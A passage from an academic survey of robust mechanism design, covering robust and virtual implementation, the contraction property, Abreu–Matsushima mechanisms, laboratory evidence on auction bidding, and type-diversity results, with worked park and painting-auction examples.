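None of this shows that the worst case is the right criterion. In *A Case for the Worst Case*, Brooks and Du argue for the approach but also discuss its weaknesses. Pavan's slides list several alternatives from 2024 onwards. Min-max regret judges a mechanism by how far it can fall short of what the planner could have earned with full knowledge. The competitive ratio uses the fraction of that amount earned instead of the shortfall. Another approach keeps the planner's best guess but considers only mechanisms with an adequate guarantee.

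The objection is strongest when the planner knows something about beliefs. Suppose the seller of the painting worth 1 or 2 is sure that each bidder puts the probability of a match between 0.65 and 0.75. The seller can lower the charge for reporting 2 to 0.25 and add 0.025 to the bidder's payoff from the bet in either outcome. Both types are then willing to take part at any belief in that range, whatever they think about each other's beliefs, and average revenue is 1.575 if the true probability is also in that range. The auction that ignores beliefs earns 1.5, so complete protection costs this seller 0.075, a little under 5 per cent of revenue.

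## Ruling out every bad outcome whatever agents believe

Ex post incentive compatibility makes honesty an equilibrium on every type space, but the agents may play a different equilibrium. In the bridge table, both residents could report light traffic when it was heavy. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer 2026) proves that replacing a mechanism with a truthful direct one is harmless in every environment only if the planner judges each mechanism by its best equilibrium. The Soviet tradition that Novikov surveys measured a rule's value separately at the best and worst solutions of the game. A planner who worries about the worst solution needs full implementation.

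A planner who knows the agents' beliefs and can use any payments can remove bad equilibria fairly easily. With private values and independent types, Whitmeyer constructs bets between agents on one another's reports. The bets pay zero on average when everyone else is honest, and they make honesty the only equilibrium at almost no cost to the planner. However, the planner must calculate them from the probability of each type, so they depend on the model of beliefs, as the surplus-extracting bets did.

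Bergemann and Morris (2003), in *Robust Implementation*, give an example of what can go wrong when the planner does not know the agents' beliefs. Ann and Bob each have payoff type 1 or 2, and there is one outcome for each of the four pairs of types. Both agents get 3 from the outcome that matches both their types, 1 from the outcome that matches neither, and 0 from the other two. The planner wants the outcome that matches both types and asks each agent for their type. Honesty is an ex post equilibrium, but so is the profile in which both always lie. When both lie, each gets 1, and if only one of them told the truth instead, both would get 0. This holds at every pair of types, so mutual lying is an equilibrium on every type space.

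The planner could let Ann add a comment on whether Bob told the truth, and reverse Bob's report if she says he lied. Ann's best message is then her true type, with the comment "truth" if Bob is always honest and "lie" if he always lies. These two cases are the only pure-strategy ex post equilibria, and both give the right outcome.

But suppose that under one convention Bob tells the truth and Ann trusts him, while under another Bob lies and Ann corrects him. Each has learned one convention and thinks the other has learned the same one with probability 1 − ε, where ε is less than one half. It is then an equilibrium for each agent to follow the convention they learned. With probability ε the conventions differ, and both agents get 0. A type space with one type for each payoff type leaves out the conventions, because they affect nobody's payoff. Bergemann and Morris report that, in this example,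 no single finite mechanism gives the right outcome in every equilibrium on every type space.

### Deleting messages without a model of beliefs

A planner can check whether a finite mechanism excludes every bad equilibrium on every type space by finding the rationalizable messages of each payoff type, without examining the type spaces one by one.

The messages that survive every round of elimination are exactly those that agents could send in some equilibrium on some type space. In any equilibrium, each message sent is a best reply to other messages sent in that equilibrium, so none of them can be the first to be eliminated, and they all survive. Conversely, if a message survives every round for some payoff type, then some belief about the others' payoff types and surviving messages makes it a best reply. We can therefore build a type space with one type for each pair of a payoff type and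 a surviving message, and give each type the belief that justifies its message. It is then an equilibrium for every type to send its own message. Bergemann and Morris (2009), in *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, trace this reasoning to work by Brandenburger and Dekel in 1987.

A mechanism thus robustly implements f if, for every profile of payoff types, every combination of surviving messages leads to the outcome f prescribes. The procedure uses the agents' payoffs and the rules of the mechanism but no information about beliefs. Assuming equilibrium therefore does not help a planner who allows for every type space, because the agents may still behave in any way consistent with common knowledge of their rationality.

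### How far a report can stray

Bergemann and Morris illustrate the procedure with a public good. Suppose a town of I residents is choosing the size x of a park, which costs ½x² to build. Resident i's payoff is

(θᵢ + γ Σⱼ≠ᵢ θⱼ) x

plus any money received. Each payoff type lies between 0 and 1, and γ ≥ 0 measures how much the other residents' information matters to resident i. The size that maximises total benefit minus cost is (1 + γ(I − 1)) times the sum of the types. The council asks for the types, builds the size that would be right if the reports were true, and charges each resident

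(1 + γ(I − 1)) (γ θᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ θⱼ + ½θᵢ²),

also calculated from the reports. With these charges, honesty is an ex post equilibrium for every γ.

Now let Ann have type θ and report r, and let the others' true types add up to T and their reports to R. Apart from a constant factor, her payoff is

(θ + γT)(r + R) − γrR − ½r².

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives her best reply, r = θ + γ(T − R). She reports her true type plus γ times the total amount by which she expects the others to understate theirs. For example, if her type is 0.5, γ is 0.25 and she expects Bob and Carol to understate by 0.2 each, she reports 0.6. If she expects them to report truthfully, her best reply is to report truthfully too.

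At the start of the deletion procedure, the others may report anything between 0 and 1. Each of them can be wrong by at most 1, so their reports together are wrong by at most I − 1, and Ann's best reply lies within γ(I − 1) of the truth. The same is true of everyone else. In the second round, then, the others' reports are wrong by at most γ(I − 1) each, and Ann's best reply lies within γ(I − 1) × γ(I − 1) of the truth. After k rounds, no surviving report differs from the truth by more than

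(γ(I − 1))ᵏ.

With three residents and γ = 0.25, this bound is 0.5 after one round, 0.25 after two, and below 0.001 after ten. Only honest reports survive every round, so the council chooses the right park whatever the residents believe about one another.

With γ = 0.6, each round multiplies the bound by 1.2. The bound starts at 1 and can only grow, so the procedure deletes nothing. Some type space must therefore have a bad equilibrium. In one simple example, payoff types lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Each resident is either an overstater, who adds 0.1 to the truth, or an understater, who subtracts 0.1, and thinks that each of the other two is the opposite kind with probability 11/12. An overstater then expects the others to understate by 0.083 each on average, or 0.167 in total, so her best reply is to overstate by 0.6 × 0.167 = 0.1. By the same reasoning, an understater's best reply is to understate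 by 0.1. If all three have type 0.5 and happen to be overstaters, the park is a fifth too large. With γ = 0.25, overstating by 0.1 would be a best reply only for someone who expected the others to understate by 0.2 each, and no resident understates by more than 0.1.

No other mechanism would help when γ = 0.6. Suppose Ann is sure that Bob and Carol have type 0.917 if her own type is 0 and type 0.083 if her own type is 1, with her belief falling linearly for types in between. Each unit of park is then worth 1.1 to her whatever her type. So in any mechanism, a message that is a best reply for one of her payoff types is a best reply for all of them, as long as she expects the same messages from the others. The same goes for Bob and Carol. Some messages therefore survive every round for all payoff types, and if the residents send them, the size of the park does not depend on their types.

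The beliefs in these examples do not come from a common prior, and this matters a great deal. Let dᵢ be the amount by which resident i overstates. The best reply makes dᵢ equal to −γ times the sum of the others' overstatements that i expects. Multiply this equation by dᵢ, average over the common prior and add up over residents. The result is that

(1 − γ) Σ dᵢ² + γ (Σ dᵢ)²

averages zero. If γ is between 0 and 1, neither term can be negative, so every dᵢ must be zero. (If some reports are stuck at 0 or 1, the average is at most zero, and the conclusion is the same.) Bergemann and Morris accordingly report that every equilibrium on every type space with a common prior gives the right outcome for γ between 0 and 1, even when the deletion procedure fails. A council that is confident its residents share a prior can therefore use this mechanism when γ is 0.6. Negative values of γ offer no such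 relief. Residents then want to overstate when others do, and whenever robust implementation fails, there are bad equilibria with a common prior too.

### The contraction property

The argument also works beyond the park's linear payoff. Bergemann and Morris assume that everyone's payoff types affect agent i's preferences only through a single number hᵢ(θ), which rises with i's own type. In the park, this number is θᵢ + γ Σⱼ≠ᵢ θⱼ. They also assume single crossing, which means that agent i's preference between any two outcomes changes direction at most once as hᵢ rises.

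Let β be a pattern of possible misreports. It gives each payoff type θᵢ a set βᵢ(θᵢ) of reports that includes the true one. The contraction property requires that for every β that allows any lie at all, there be some agent i, payoff type θᵢ and lie θ′ᵢ in βᵢ(θᵢ) such that

sign(θᵢ − θ′ᵢ) = sign(hᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) − hᵢ(θ′ᵢ, θ′₋ᵢ))

for all types θ₋ᵢ of the others and all reports θ′₋ᵢ that β allows those types to make. Suppose Ann is this agent and her lie is too low. Then the value of hᵢ that the planner calculates from the reports is also too low, however the others misreport. Ann would gain by raising her report a little, so her lie is not a best reply to any belief that β allows, and the procedure deletes it. Since the property covers every β, the procedure cannot stop until only honest reports remain.

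The gain from raising her report depends on a strict form of ex post incentive compatibility, in which honesty is strictly better than every false report when the others are honest. Bergemann and Morris prove that this condition and the contraction property together are sufficient for robust implementation, and that the planner needs only the direct mechanism, which simply asks agents to report. They also prove a converse for responsive social choice functions, where any change in an agent's report changes the outcome for at least some reports of the others. If any mechanism with compact message sets (closed and bounded ones, for instance) robustly implements such a function, then both conditions hold. So if the direct mechanism fails for a responsive function, every more elaborate mechanism with compact message sets fails too. Bergemann and Morris see this as an advantage of their approach,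 because the robustness requirement makes complex mechanisms useless and the theorist doesn't have to forbid them.

When hᵢ is linear, with weight 1 on agent i's own type and weight γᵢⱼ on agent j's, the contraction property holds exactly when the matrix of absolute weights |γᵢⱼ|, with zeros on the diagonal, has its largest eigenvalue below 1. If all the weights equal γ, then |γ| must be below 1/(I − 1), so that each agent's own information counts for more than everyone else's put together. A weight of 0.25 is low enough for a town of four but not for a town of five, and a town of 101 needs a weight below 0.01. If the weights are unequal, some can exceed this bound as long as others are small enough. With two agents, only the product of the two weights has to be below 1 in absolute value, so Bob's information can matter twice as much to Ann as her own if hers matters less than half as much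 to Bob as his own.

If γ is 1, the property fails for any number of agents. Everyone then values the good equally, so agents have common interests. An efficient planner wants what the agents want, so ex post incentive compatibility holds automatically. But no mechanism can robustly implement a responsive function, because agents with common interests can still misread one another's messages.

With private values, γ is 0 and the property always holds. Strict ex post incentive compatibility then makes honesty strictly dominant, so the first round of deletion removes every lie. Full implementation therefore requires no condition beyond strict dominance.

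The second-price auction and its interdependent-value version do not meet this condition, since a bidder who changes her report slightly usually changes neither the winner nor the price. Bergemann and Morris therefore modify the auction so that, with a small probability, bidder i gets the painting with a chance proportional to her report. The payments change to match, so every change in a report has some effect. The modified auction is robustly implementable if γ is below 1/(I − 1), which makes the efficient auction virtually implementable. With γ equal to one half, as in Ann and Bob's earlier auction, that bound holds for two bidders but not for three.

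Interdependence often arises because agents have different information about the same thing. In one of Bergemann and Morris's models, two agents each see a signal that is the sum of a common component, a private component and noise, all normally distributed. If all the variances are equal, the other agent's signal has a weight of 0.2. This weight rises if the agent's own signal is noisier. The product of the two agents' weights is below 1 whenever the private components vary, so the contraction property is not demanding in this two-agent model.

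This derivation assumes that everyone knows the distribution of the signals, whereas robust implementation assumes that the planner knows nothing about beliefs. Bergemann and Morris, whom Ilya Segal prompted to consider this tension, answer that agents could receive further information about one another's signals, whether or not it is consistent with a common prior, as long as it would not change their estimate of the good's value if they knew all the signals. They admit that this is a stark story.

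### Rewards for exposing a lie

The general version of the contraction property does not need single crossing or one-dimensional types. It is called robust monotonicity, and it extends the idea of paying a whistle-blower that lies behind Maskin monotonicity. For every pattern of misreports β that could lead to a wrong outcome, there must be an agent i, a payoff type θᵢ and a lie θ′ᵢ in βᵢ(θᵢ) for which the planner can find a suitable reward. For each profile of reports θ′₋ᵢ by the others, the reward is an outcome y such that

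uᵢ(y, (θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ)) > uᵢ(f(θ′ᵢ, θ′₋ᵢ), (θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ))

for every θ₋ᵢ that could be behind those reports under β, and

uᵢ(f(θ″ᵢ, θ′₋ᵢ), (θ″ᵢ, θ′₋ᵢ)) ≥ uᵢ(y, (θ″ᵢ, θ′₋ᵢ))

for every payoff type θ″ᵢ of agent i. The first inequality gives the whistle-blower a reason to speak up when the others may be lying. The second ensures that no payoff type of agent i wants the reward when the others are telling the truth.

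In Maskin's setting, the whistle-blower knows the true state, so the reward only has to attract her in that state. Here, the same reward has to attract her whatever she believes about the others' types, as long as her beliefs are compatible with their reports. In the park example with γ = 0.25, a suitable reward for an agent who understates her type is the outcome the council would have chosen if her report had been slightly higher.

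Bergemann and Morris (2011), in *Robust implementation in general mechanisms*, prove that robust monotonicity, which is strictly stronger than Maskin monotonicity, is necessary for robust implementation and, with mild extra assumptions, sufficient. Ex post incentive compatibility is also necessary. If agents can move in turn and see what others have done, a weaker condition can replace robust monotonicity. Müller (2018), in *Robust Implementation in Weakly Perfect Bayesian Strategies*, calls this condition dynamic robust monotonicity and shows that, together with ex post incentive compatibility and a technical condition, it characterises what such mechanisms can robustly implement.

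A planner might instead ask only that every ex post equilibrium give the right outcome. Bergemann and Morris (2008), in *Ex post implementation*, show that this requires ex post monotonicity, which is weaker than robust monotonicity but neither implies Maskin monotonicity nor follows from it. They use the auction with interdependent values as an example of a rule that satisfies ex post but not Maskin monotonicity. When Ann's signal was 80 and Bob's 60, with γ = ½, Ann won and paid 90 for a painting worth 110 to her and 100 to Bob. If the signals are instead 85 and 50, the painting is still worth 110 to Ann but only 92.5 to Bob. "Ann wins and pays 90" has not fallen in either agent's ranking, so Maskin monotonicity would require the rule to choose it again, but the auction now charges her 1.5 × 50 = 75.

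A more demanding notion of equilibrium can make full implementation easier because it can also rule out bad equilibria. A bad equilibrium is an ex post equilibrium only if every lie in it is a best reply at every profile of types, and few lies are. In the park with γ = 0.6, honesty is the only ex post equilibrium of the direct mechanism. But the overstaters and understaters are also in equilibrium, because each of them is responding to a belief about the others' kinds, and ex post equilibrium doesn't take such beliefs into account. A planner who checks only the ex post equilibria would miss this equilibrium.

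### Mechanisms with endless messages

Outside the single-crossing setting, the proof that robust monotonicity is sufficient relies on mechanisms with infinitely many messages. These typically include an integer game, in which certain disagreements lead to a contest of numbers like the one in Maskin's mechanism, except that the numbers have no upper limit and the highest wins. No number is a best reply, because a higher one always wins, so no equilibrium can involve this part of the mechanism.

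Many economists find such a proof unsatisfying. Real people in an integer game would name some number, and the theory does not predict what would happen then. Matthew Jackson criticised these constructions in 1992, and Holden, Kartik and Tercieux call them "unappealing for well-known reasons". They instead assume that agents slightly prefer honesty, in which case simple mechanisms can often suffice, at least when agents know the state.

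Maskin and Sjostrom defend such mechanisms on the grounds that they only mark the limits of what is possible. A planner must fail when robust monotonicity fails, even if integer games are allowed. The contraction results do not need integer games, since asking agents for their types works whenever any mechanism with compact message sets would. In other settings, requiring a finite mechanism limits what the planner can achieve. In an example from Bergemann and Morris's 2003 paper, the planner can succeed on every finite type space by choosing a finite mechanism for each, but no single finite mechanism succeeds on all of them.

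Kunimoto and Saran (2020), in *Robust Implementation in Rationalizable Strategies in General Mechanisms*, point out that an infinite mechanism may have no equilibrium on some type space even though some messages survive repeated deletion there. If the planner requires only that some messages survive and that all of them lead to the right outcome, a weaker form of robust monotonicity is necessary and almost sufficient. The two forms are equivalent for responsive functions, and implementation in surviving messages is equivalent to implementation in equilibrium for finite mechanisms. The difference therefore arises only when a planner uses an infinite mechanism for a function that ignores some of the agents' information.

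### Which bad equilibria would people play?

Many practical rules for settings with private values make honesty only weakly dominant, so they also have bad equilibria. Suppose a painting is worth 80 to Ann and 60 to Bob, and both know this. In a second-price auction, Bob could bid 100 and Ann 0. Bob gets the painting for nothing, and Ann could win only by paying 100, so neither gains by changing their bid.

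Saijo and colleagues defined secure implementation in 2007 to exclude such cases. It requires that honesty be a dominant strategy and that every Nash equilibrium give the right outcome when the agents know one another's payoff types. Adachi showed in 2014 that this is equivalent to requiring the right outcome in every equilibrium under every common prior. Few rules qualify. When voters choose a point on a line and each prefers points nearer to a favourite, the only rules that qualify let one voter dictate the choice among the possible outcomes.

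Velez and Brown (2026), in *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium*, argue that people would not play many of the equilibria behind these negative results. In laboratory games, people make mistakes but use messages with higher expected payoffs more often. Velez and Brown call such behaviour payoff-monotone and count an equilibrium as plausible only if payoff-monotone behaviour can come arbitrarily close to it. Since a dominant message never has a lower expected payoff than another, agents in a plausible equilibrium must use it at least as often as they would if they chose at random.

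For example, this excludes a bad equilibrium of top trading cycles, a rule for exchanging houses. In the simplest case, Ann and Bob each own a house and prefer the other's. Each points to a house, and they swap if each points to the other's. Both pointing to their own house is an equilibrium, because neither can bring about the swap alone. However, pointing to Bob's house is dominant for Ann, and she must do it at least half the time in any plausible equilibrium. Bob then strictly prefers to point to hers. The same reasoning applies to Ann, so they swap in the only plausible equilibrium.

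Median voting works in a similar way. Three voters with favourite points 10, 20 and 30 each report a point, and the median report wins. If all three report 90, no single voter can change the result. In a plausible equilibrium, though, everyone is honest some of the time. The voter at 10 will sometimes face reports of 20 and 90, and then reporting 90 instead of 10 moves the outcome from 20 to 90. This makes reporting 90 worse for her than reporting honestly, so she stops doing it.

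Both rules are non-bossy, meaning that an agent's lie cannot change the outcome without changing her own payoff. Velez and Brown prove that the direct mechanism gives the right outcome in every plausible equilibrium, under every common prior, if and only if honesty is a dominant strategy and the rule is non-bossy. Top trading cycles (with strict preferences) and median voting satisfy both conditions, although neither is securely implementable.

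The second-price auction is bossy, because a losing bidder can change the price the winner pays without affecting his own payoff. Suppose bids must be 1, 2 or 3 and the bidders know that their values are 3 and 2. In one plausible equilibrium, the stronger bidder bids 3 and the weaker one bids 1 or 2 with equal probability, so half the time the price is 1 instead of 2. If each bidder thinks every combination of values is possible, all plausible equilibria give the right outcome, because a false bid might lower the bidder's own payoff.

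Velez and Brown support this contrast with a second-price auction experiment that Andreoni and colleagues published in 2007. Bidders faced the same sets of values under two conditions, knowing only their own value in one and everyone's values in the other. Velez and Brown recalculated the results from 300 auctions in each condition. The second-highest value, which the price should equal, averaged 56.5 tokens.

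| | Bidders know only their own value | Bidders know all values |
|---|---|---|
| Bids equal to the bidder's value | 68% | 51% |
| Average price | 56.3 | 60.7 |
| Auctions where the price equals the second-highest value | 67% | 37% |
| Average gap between the two, as a share of the average second-highest value | 6.1% | 17.4% |
| The same gap in the last ten rounds | 1.0% | 15.1% |

With experience, the errors almost disappeared when bidders knew only their own value, but they persisted when bidders knew all the values. In that condition losing bidders tended to overbid, which Andreoni and colleagues attribute to spite. Inefficient outcomes like the one caused by Bob's bid of 100 were rare, since the winner's value averaged at least 95 per cent of the highest value in both conditions. This also fits the theory, in which every plausible equilibrium of the auction is efficient.

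The experiment supports the prediction that what bidders know about one another affects how well the auction works. It did not test top trading cycles or median voting. The case for those rules rests on the theorem and on how well payoff-monotone models generally fit laboratory data. People do report dishonestly in experiments with top trading cycles. Velez and Brown claim that experienced players will not settle into an equilibrium with the wrong outcome, which is less reassuring for a planner who uses the rule once, with novices.

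Their results also assume a common prior and private values. They describe full implementation as excessively restrictive when priors can differ, even with private values. They leave interdependent values as an open question because their method relies on dominant strategies. Their results therefore don't cover the park with γ = 0.6, where values are interdependent and priors can differ.

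## Accepting a small chance of the wrong outcome

Velez and Brown set aside equilibria that people are unlikely to play. A planner can instead guard against every equilibrium and accept a small chance of the wrong outcome. This approach, called virtual implementation, requires every equilibrium to produce a lottery that gives the desired outcome with probability as close to one as the planner likes.

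Accepting even a small chance of a wrong outcome helps, because the planner can then offer agents lotteries, and their choices can reveal the state. The council wants the bridge in heavy traffic and the ferry in light traffic, but Ann prefers the bridge and Bob the ferry in both states. Suppose the council can also do nothing, and Ann values that at 0, the ferry at 5, and the bridge at 15 in heavy traffic and 7 in light traffic. The bridge is her favourite in both states, so Maskin monotonicity still fails. But the council can let her choose between the ferry for certain and a coin toss between the bridge and nothing. She takes the coin toss in heavy traffic, when it is worth 7.5 to her, and the ferry in light traffic, when the coin toss is worth only 3.5.

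Her choice reveals the traffic, but the council can't simply act on it. Ann always wants the bridge, so if choosing the coin toss led to a bridge, she would always choose it. *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies* (Abreu and Matsushima, 1992) shows how to use such answers without giving people a reason to distort them. It proves that if at least three players all know the state, then under very weak conditions a finite mechanism can virtually implement any social choice function. The proof assumes only that players repeatedly delete strictly dominated strategies.

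### Thirty small decisions and one small fine

The matching example from the previous section, where Ann and Bob might both lie about their types, shows how the device works. Each gets 3 from the outcome that matches both types, 1 from the outcome that matches neither, and 0 from the other two.

The planner can test Ann by letting her choose between two coin tosses. One is between the two outcomes that match her if she is type 1, and the other is between the two that match her if she is type 2. Whatever Bob's type is, the coin toss for her true type is worth 1.5 to her and the other is worth 0.5. If the planner carries out her choice with probability 0.05, choosing dishonestly lowers her expected payoff by 0.05. This loss is too small to make her honest in the main decision, where she can gain almost 1 by joining Bob in a lie, so the planner divides the main decision into small pieces.

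Each agent makes an opening report of their type and then reports it thirty more times. With probability 0.05 the planner carries out the coin toss that fits Ann's opening report, and with probability 0.05 the one that fits Bob's. Otherwise the planner picks one of the thirty later rounds at random, each with an overall probability of 0.03, and chooses the outcome that matches both reports in that round. The first agent to contradict their own opening report pays a fine of 0.04, and both pay if they first do so in the same round.

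An opening report affects only the test and the fine. A false one costs 0.05 and saves at most 0.04, so the first round of deletion removes it. If Ann then plans to lie in the first of the thirty later reports, she is certain to be fined, because nobody can contradict themselves earlier. If she tells the truth instead and Bob is honest, she gains 0.09. If Bob lies, she loses 0.03 but avoids the fine, since Bob is now the first to contradict himself. Truth is better in both cases, so the second round removes lies from the first of these reports. The same argument then applies to each later report in turn, and after 31 rounds only honest reports remain.

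Nobody pays the fine, and the outcome is right with probability 0.95. To raise this probability to 0.995, the planner can run each test with probability 0.005, lower the fine to 0.004, and use 330 later rounds with probability 0.003 each.

No step depended on what Ann believes about Bob, so the mechanism works on every type space. In this example, no finite mechanism can do that without fines or errors. But this mechanism is complex, and with thirty later rounds Ann already has more than two billion possible messages.

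### Why standard models ask for little else

The test works because Ann's two types rank some lotteries differently. Abreu and Matsushima turned this into a general condition in a second 1992 paper, for the standard model where everyone knows the type space. Their procedure first groups together an agent's types that rank all lotteries over outcomes the same way, given their beliefs. It then splits any group whose types differ in how they rank lotteries that depend on the other agents' groups, and repeats this step until no group splits. A social choice function is measurable in their sense if it treats types in the same final group alike.

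Bergemann and Morris report that, in the standard model, a finite mechanism can virtually implement f if and only if f satisfies both this condition and Bayesian incentive compatibility. Their result relies on an economic assumption that makes small individual punishments possible. Tolerating errors doesn't relax incentive compatibility. If Ann strictly gains by lying when the planner carries out f exactly, she also gains when the planner carries out something close enough to f.

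Measurability is usually not restrictive. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol are bidding for a painting worth θᵢ + γ Σⱼ≠ᵢ θⱼ to bidder i, and everyone knows that their types are independent and how they are distributed. Whatever her own type, Ann then expects the same total of Bob's and Carol's types, so her expected value for the painting rises with her type. Asking her about prices therefore separates all her types at once, however large γ is. Serrano and Vohra found an economic example in 2001 in which measurability rules out every useful function, but they later argued that such failures are rare. Researchers therefore concluded that full implementation requires almost nothing beyond incentive compatibility.

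### Would people follow the reasoning?

Glazer and Rosenthal objected in 1992 that people would not carry out so many rounds of deletion, and Abreu and Matsushima disagreed. Sefton and Yavaş (1996), in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*, tested this in an experiment. Two players each choose red or blue. Matching on red earns each player 480 points, matching on blue earns 240, and a mismatch earns nothing. To induce blue, the experimenters split the game into 4, 8 or 12 equal pieces and imposed a 90-point fine on whoever chose red earliest. With 8 or 12 pieces, one red match is worth 60 or 40 points, less than the fine, so repeated deletion leaves only blue. With 4 pieces, a red match is worth 120 points, and all-blue is only one of many equilibria.

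Thirty students took part in each version and played 14 paid rounds, each against a new opponent. In the last seven rounds of the 8-piece and 12-piece versions, only one decision in thirty was all blue. Players typically chose blue three or four times and then switched to red. In the final round of the 4-piece version, 29 of the 30 players chose all blue. The players seem to have reasoned a few steps ahead regardless of the number of pieces, which casts doubt on a mechanism that needs 31 steps of reasoning.

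The goal in this experiment was odd, since blue was worse for both players. In a second experiment, blue was better for both but riskier. More pieces did lead to more blue choices there, although theory still predicted behaviour poorly. *Virtual Implementation in Separable Bayesian Environments Using Simple Mechanisms* (Arya, Glover and Young, 1995) gives separability conditions under which a simpler mechanism works, with only two rounds of deletion and a message set that does not grow as the approximation improves.

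### Which payoff types can a planner tell apart?

Bergemann and Morris suspected that measurability looks weak only because the standard model, like the surplus-extracting seller, ties each payoff type to particular beliefs. They asked how restrictive the condition is when agents may hold any beliefs. They call two payoff types of an agent strategically distinguishable if, in some finite mechanism, the two types have no rationalizable message in common. If two types are indistinguishable, every finite mechanism has a message that either might send, so the planner cannot be sure of treating them differently.

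Suppose the three bidders have types between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.25. Depending on her beliefs about Bob and Carol, Ann could value the painting at anything from 0.1 to 0.6 if her type is 0.1, and from 0.7 to 1.2 if it is 0.7. We can tell these types apart by asking Ann whether she would pay 0.65. A question about price may not separate 0.1 from 0.5, because Ann could value the painting at 0.55 with either type.

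The answers still narrow down each bidder's type. A bidder who values the painting at 0.55 must have a type between 0.05 and 0.55. The planner can then ask Ann what the painting would be worth to her if Bob and Carol had given particular answers. Each of their types then lies within a range of width at most 0.5, so her beliefs about them can shift her value by at most 0.25. Ann can no longer give the same answer with type 0.1 as with type 0.5. The next question separates types more than 0.125 apart, and each further question halves that distance.

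The general procedure starts with all sets of types for every agent and deletes sets in rounds. A combination of sets for the other agents separates a set of Ann's types if, when she is sure that the others' types lie in those sets, no single ranking of lotteries is possible for every type in her set. Each round deletes the sets that every remaining combination of the others' sets separates. Two types are inseparable if the set containing just those two is never deleted. Bergemann and Morris prove that two types are strategically indistinguishable exactly when they are inseparable.

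A single mechanism can separate all the other pairs by having each agent submit a series of choices at once. At each stage the agent guesses what the others chose at earlier stages and picks a lottery that counts only if the guess is right. Later stages have so little weight that no agent distorts an earlier choice to do better at a later one.

Robust measurability requires f to treat inseparable types alike:

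f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) = f(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) for all θ₋ᵢ, whenever θᵢ and θ′ᵢ are inseparable.

Suppose the planner can reward any one agent slightly without benefiting the others, which is easy with money. Then a finite mechanism can virtually implement f on every type space if and only if f is ex post incentive compatible and robustly measurable. The proof uses the series of choices as the opening test and then applies Abreu and Matsushima's repeated reports.

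### Strong interdependence

In the painting example, a set of types survives a round only if its width is at most γ times the total width of the others' widest surviving sets. With I bidders, the widest set left after k rounds therefore has width (γ(I − 1))ᵏ, which is also the bound on false reports in the park example. If γ is at least 1/(I − 1), no set is deleted, all types are indistinguishable, and the planner can virtually implement only constant functions.

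The efficient auction satisfies ex post incentive compatibility for every γ up to 1. With three bidders and γ between 0.5 and 1, however, it fails measurability, and that failure alone prevents robust virtual implementation. In the standard model, the same auction is virtually implementable for every γ up to 1.

Exact implementation has the same threshold. Under aggregator single crossing, the setting of the previous section, robust measurability is equivalent to the contraction property. Accepting a small chance of error there makes it possible to implement rules under which honesty is only weakly best, as with the modified second-price auction, but it does not allow more interdependence. In other settings, each approach can succeed where the other fails, because neither robust measurability nor robust monotonicity implies the other.

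Letting agents move in turn can help if they draw the right conclusions from earlier moves. Müller's *Robust virtual implementation under common strong belief in rationality* (2016) assumes that agents who see a surprising move keep treating the mover as rational for as long as they can. They then learn something about the mover's payoff type, which limits the beliefs that made types inseparable. Müller's earlier *Robust Virtual Implementation in Multi-Stage Mechanisms* finds that, in a small auction with up to three bidders and two types each, all types become distinguishable unless every bidder gives all the types equal weight (γ = 1). Battigalli and Catonini's *Monotonicity and Robust Implementation under Forward Induction Reasoning* (2024) notes that the gain vanishes if agents are assumed only to start out believing in one another's rationality.

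### A list of possible beliefs

In *Robust Virtual Implementation: Toward a Reinterpretation of the Wilson Doctrine*, Artemov, Kunimoto and Serrano (2013) argue that Bergemann and Morris's negative result depends on rare coincidences. Their planner knows, perhaps from past experience, a set of first-order beliefs that each agent might hold, but knows nothing about higher-order beliefs.

In an example with three bidders, each bidder's type is 0 or 1, and γ = 0.6. Each bidder thinks the other two types are independent and that each is 0 with the same probability, which is one of the three on the planner's list: 0.1, 0.5 or 0.95. A bidder's expected value for the painting is then one of six numbers.

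| Chance that a given rival's type is 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder's own type is 0 | 1.08 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Bidder's own type is 1 | 2.08 | 1.60 | 1.06 |

All six values differ, so the planner can ask each bidder to pick one of them as her own and, with a small probability, draw a price at random and sell to her if it is below the value she picked. These choices identify everyone's payoff type. For example, a bidder who picks 1.08 must have type 0, and one who picks 1.06 must have type 1. The planner can then use the repeated reports to implement the desired outcome with high probability.

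The test would fail only if a bidder of type 1 could have the same expected value as a bidder of type 0, which happens when their probabilities differ by exactly 1/(2γ), here 0.833. Artemov and colleagues call the absence of such coincidences type diversity. When it holds, every social choice function satisfies the measurability condition. With small transfers and a finite list of beliefs, the planner can then virtually implement any function that makes truthful reporting optimal for every payoff type at every belief on the list. Artemov and colleagues show that with at least three outcomes and finite lists, almost every choice of payoffs and beliefs satisfies type diversity.

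If only Ann's list contains a coincidence, the planner may still be able to implement a non-constant function. The planner can learn Bob's type and offer Ann bets on it, which separate her two types because they hold very different beliefs about him. If every bidder's list contains a coincidence, each bidder may be certain that the others are the types that no one can separate, and then only constant functions can be implemented.

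The assumption does less to relax incentive compatibility. Kunimoto and Serrano (2010), in *Evaluating the Conditions for Robust Mechanism Design*, show that honesty has to be optimal at every profile even if the planner considers only an open and dense set of beliefs. Violations of robust monotonicity also tend to persist under small changes in beliefs, whereas violations of robust measurability typically don't.

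### Does this meet Wilson's demand?

The planner in this result must know the payoff functions, the possible payoff types and the list of possible first-order beliefs, and all three must be common knowledge among the agents. This is less than the standard model assumes, because agents with the same payoff type can hold different beliefs and higher-order beliefs are unrestricted. It is progress by Wilson's standard, but the assumption he singled out was common knowledge of what traders believe about one another's preferences, and a commonly known list of possible beliefs is a milder version of that assumption.

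How much milder depends on how finely the payoff types are spaced. If types can be any number between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.6, a bidder of type 0.50 who expects the others' types to total 1.1 values the painting at 1.16, and so does a bidder of type 0.56 who expects a total of 1. Bergemann and Morris point out that with such a continuum of types, if every payoff type can hold the same beliefs, type diversity holds only when the list has a single entry. Artemov and colleagues concede that their condition is much less appealing in a continuum, but reply that the real world may be finite, for instance because people stop after some number of decimals.

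Rounding removes the coincidence in the two-type example, because no two probabilities with two decimals differ by exactly 0.833. But some bidders of different types then have values only 0.004 apart, so a bidder who chooses the wrong value loses almost nothing. The fine has to be smaller than that loss, so if the planner runs each bidder's price test with probability 0.01, the deletion argument needs more than twenty million later reports.

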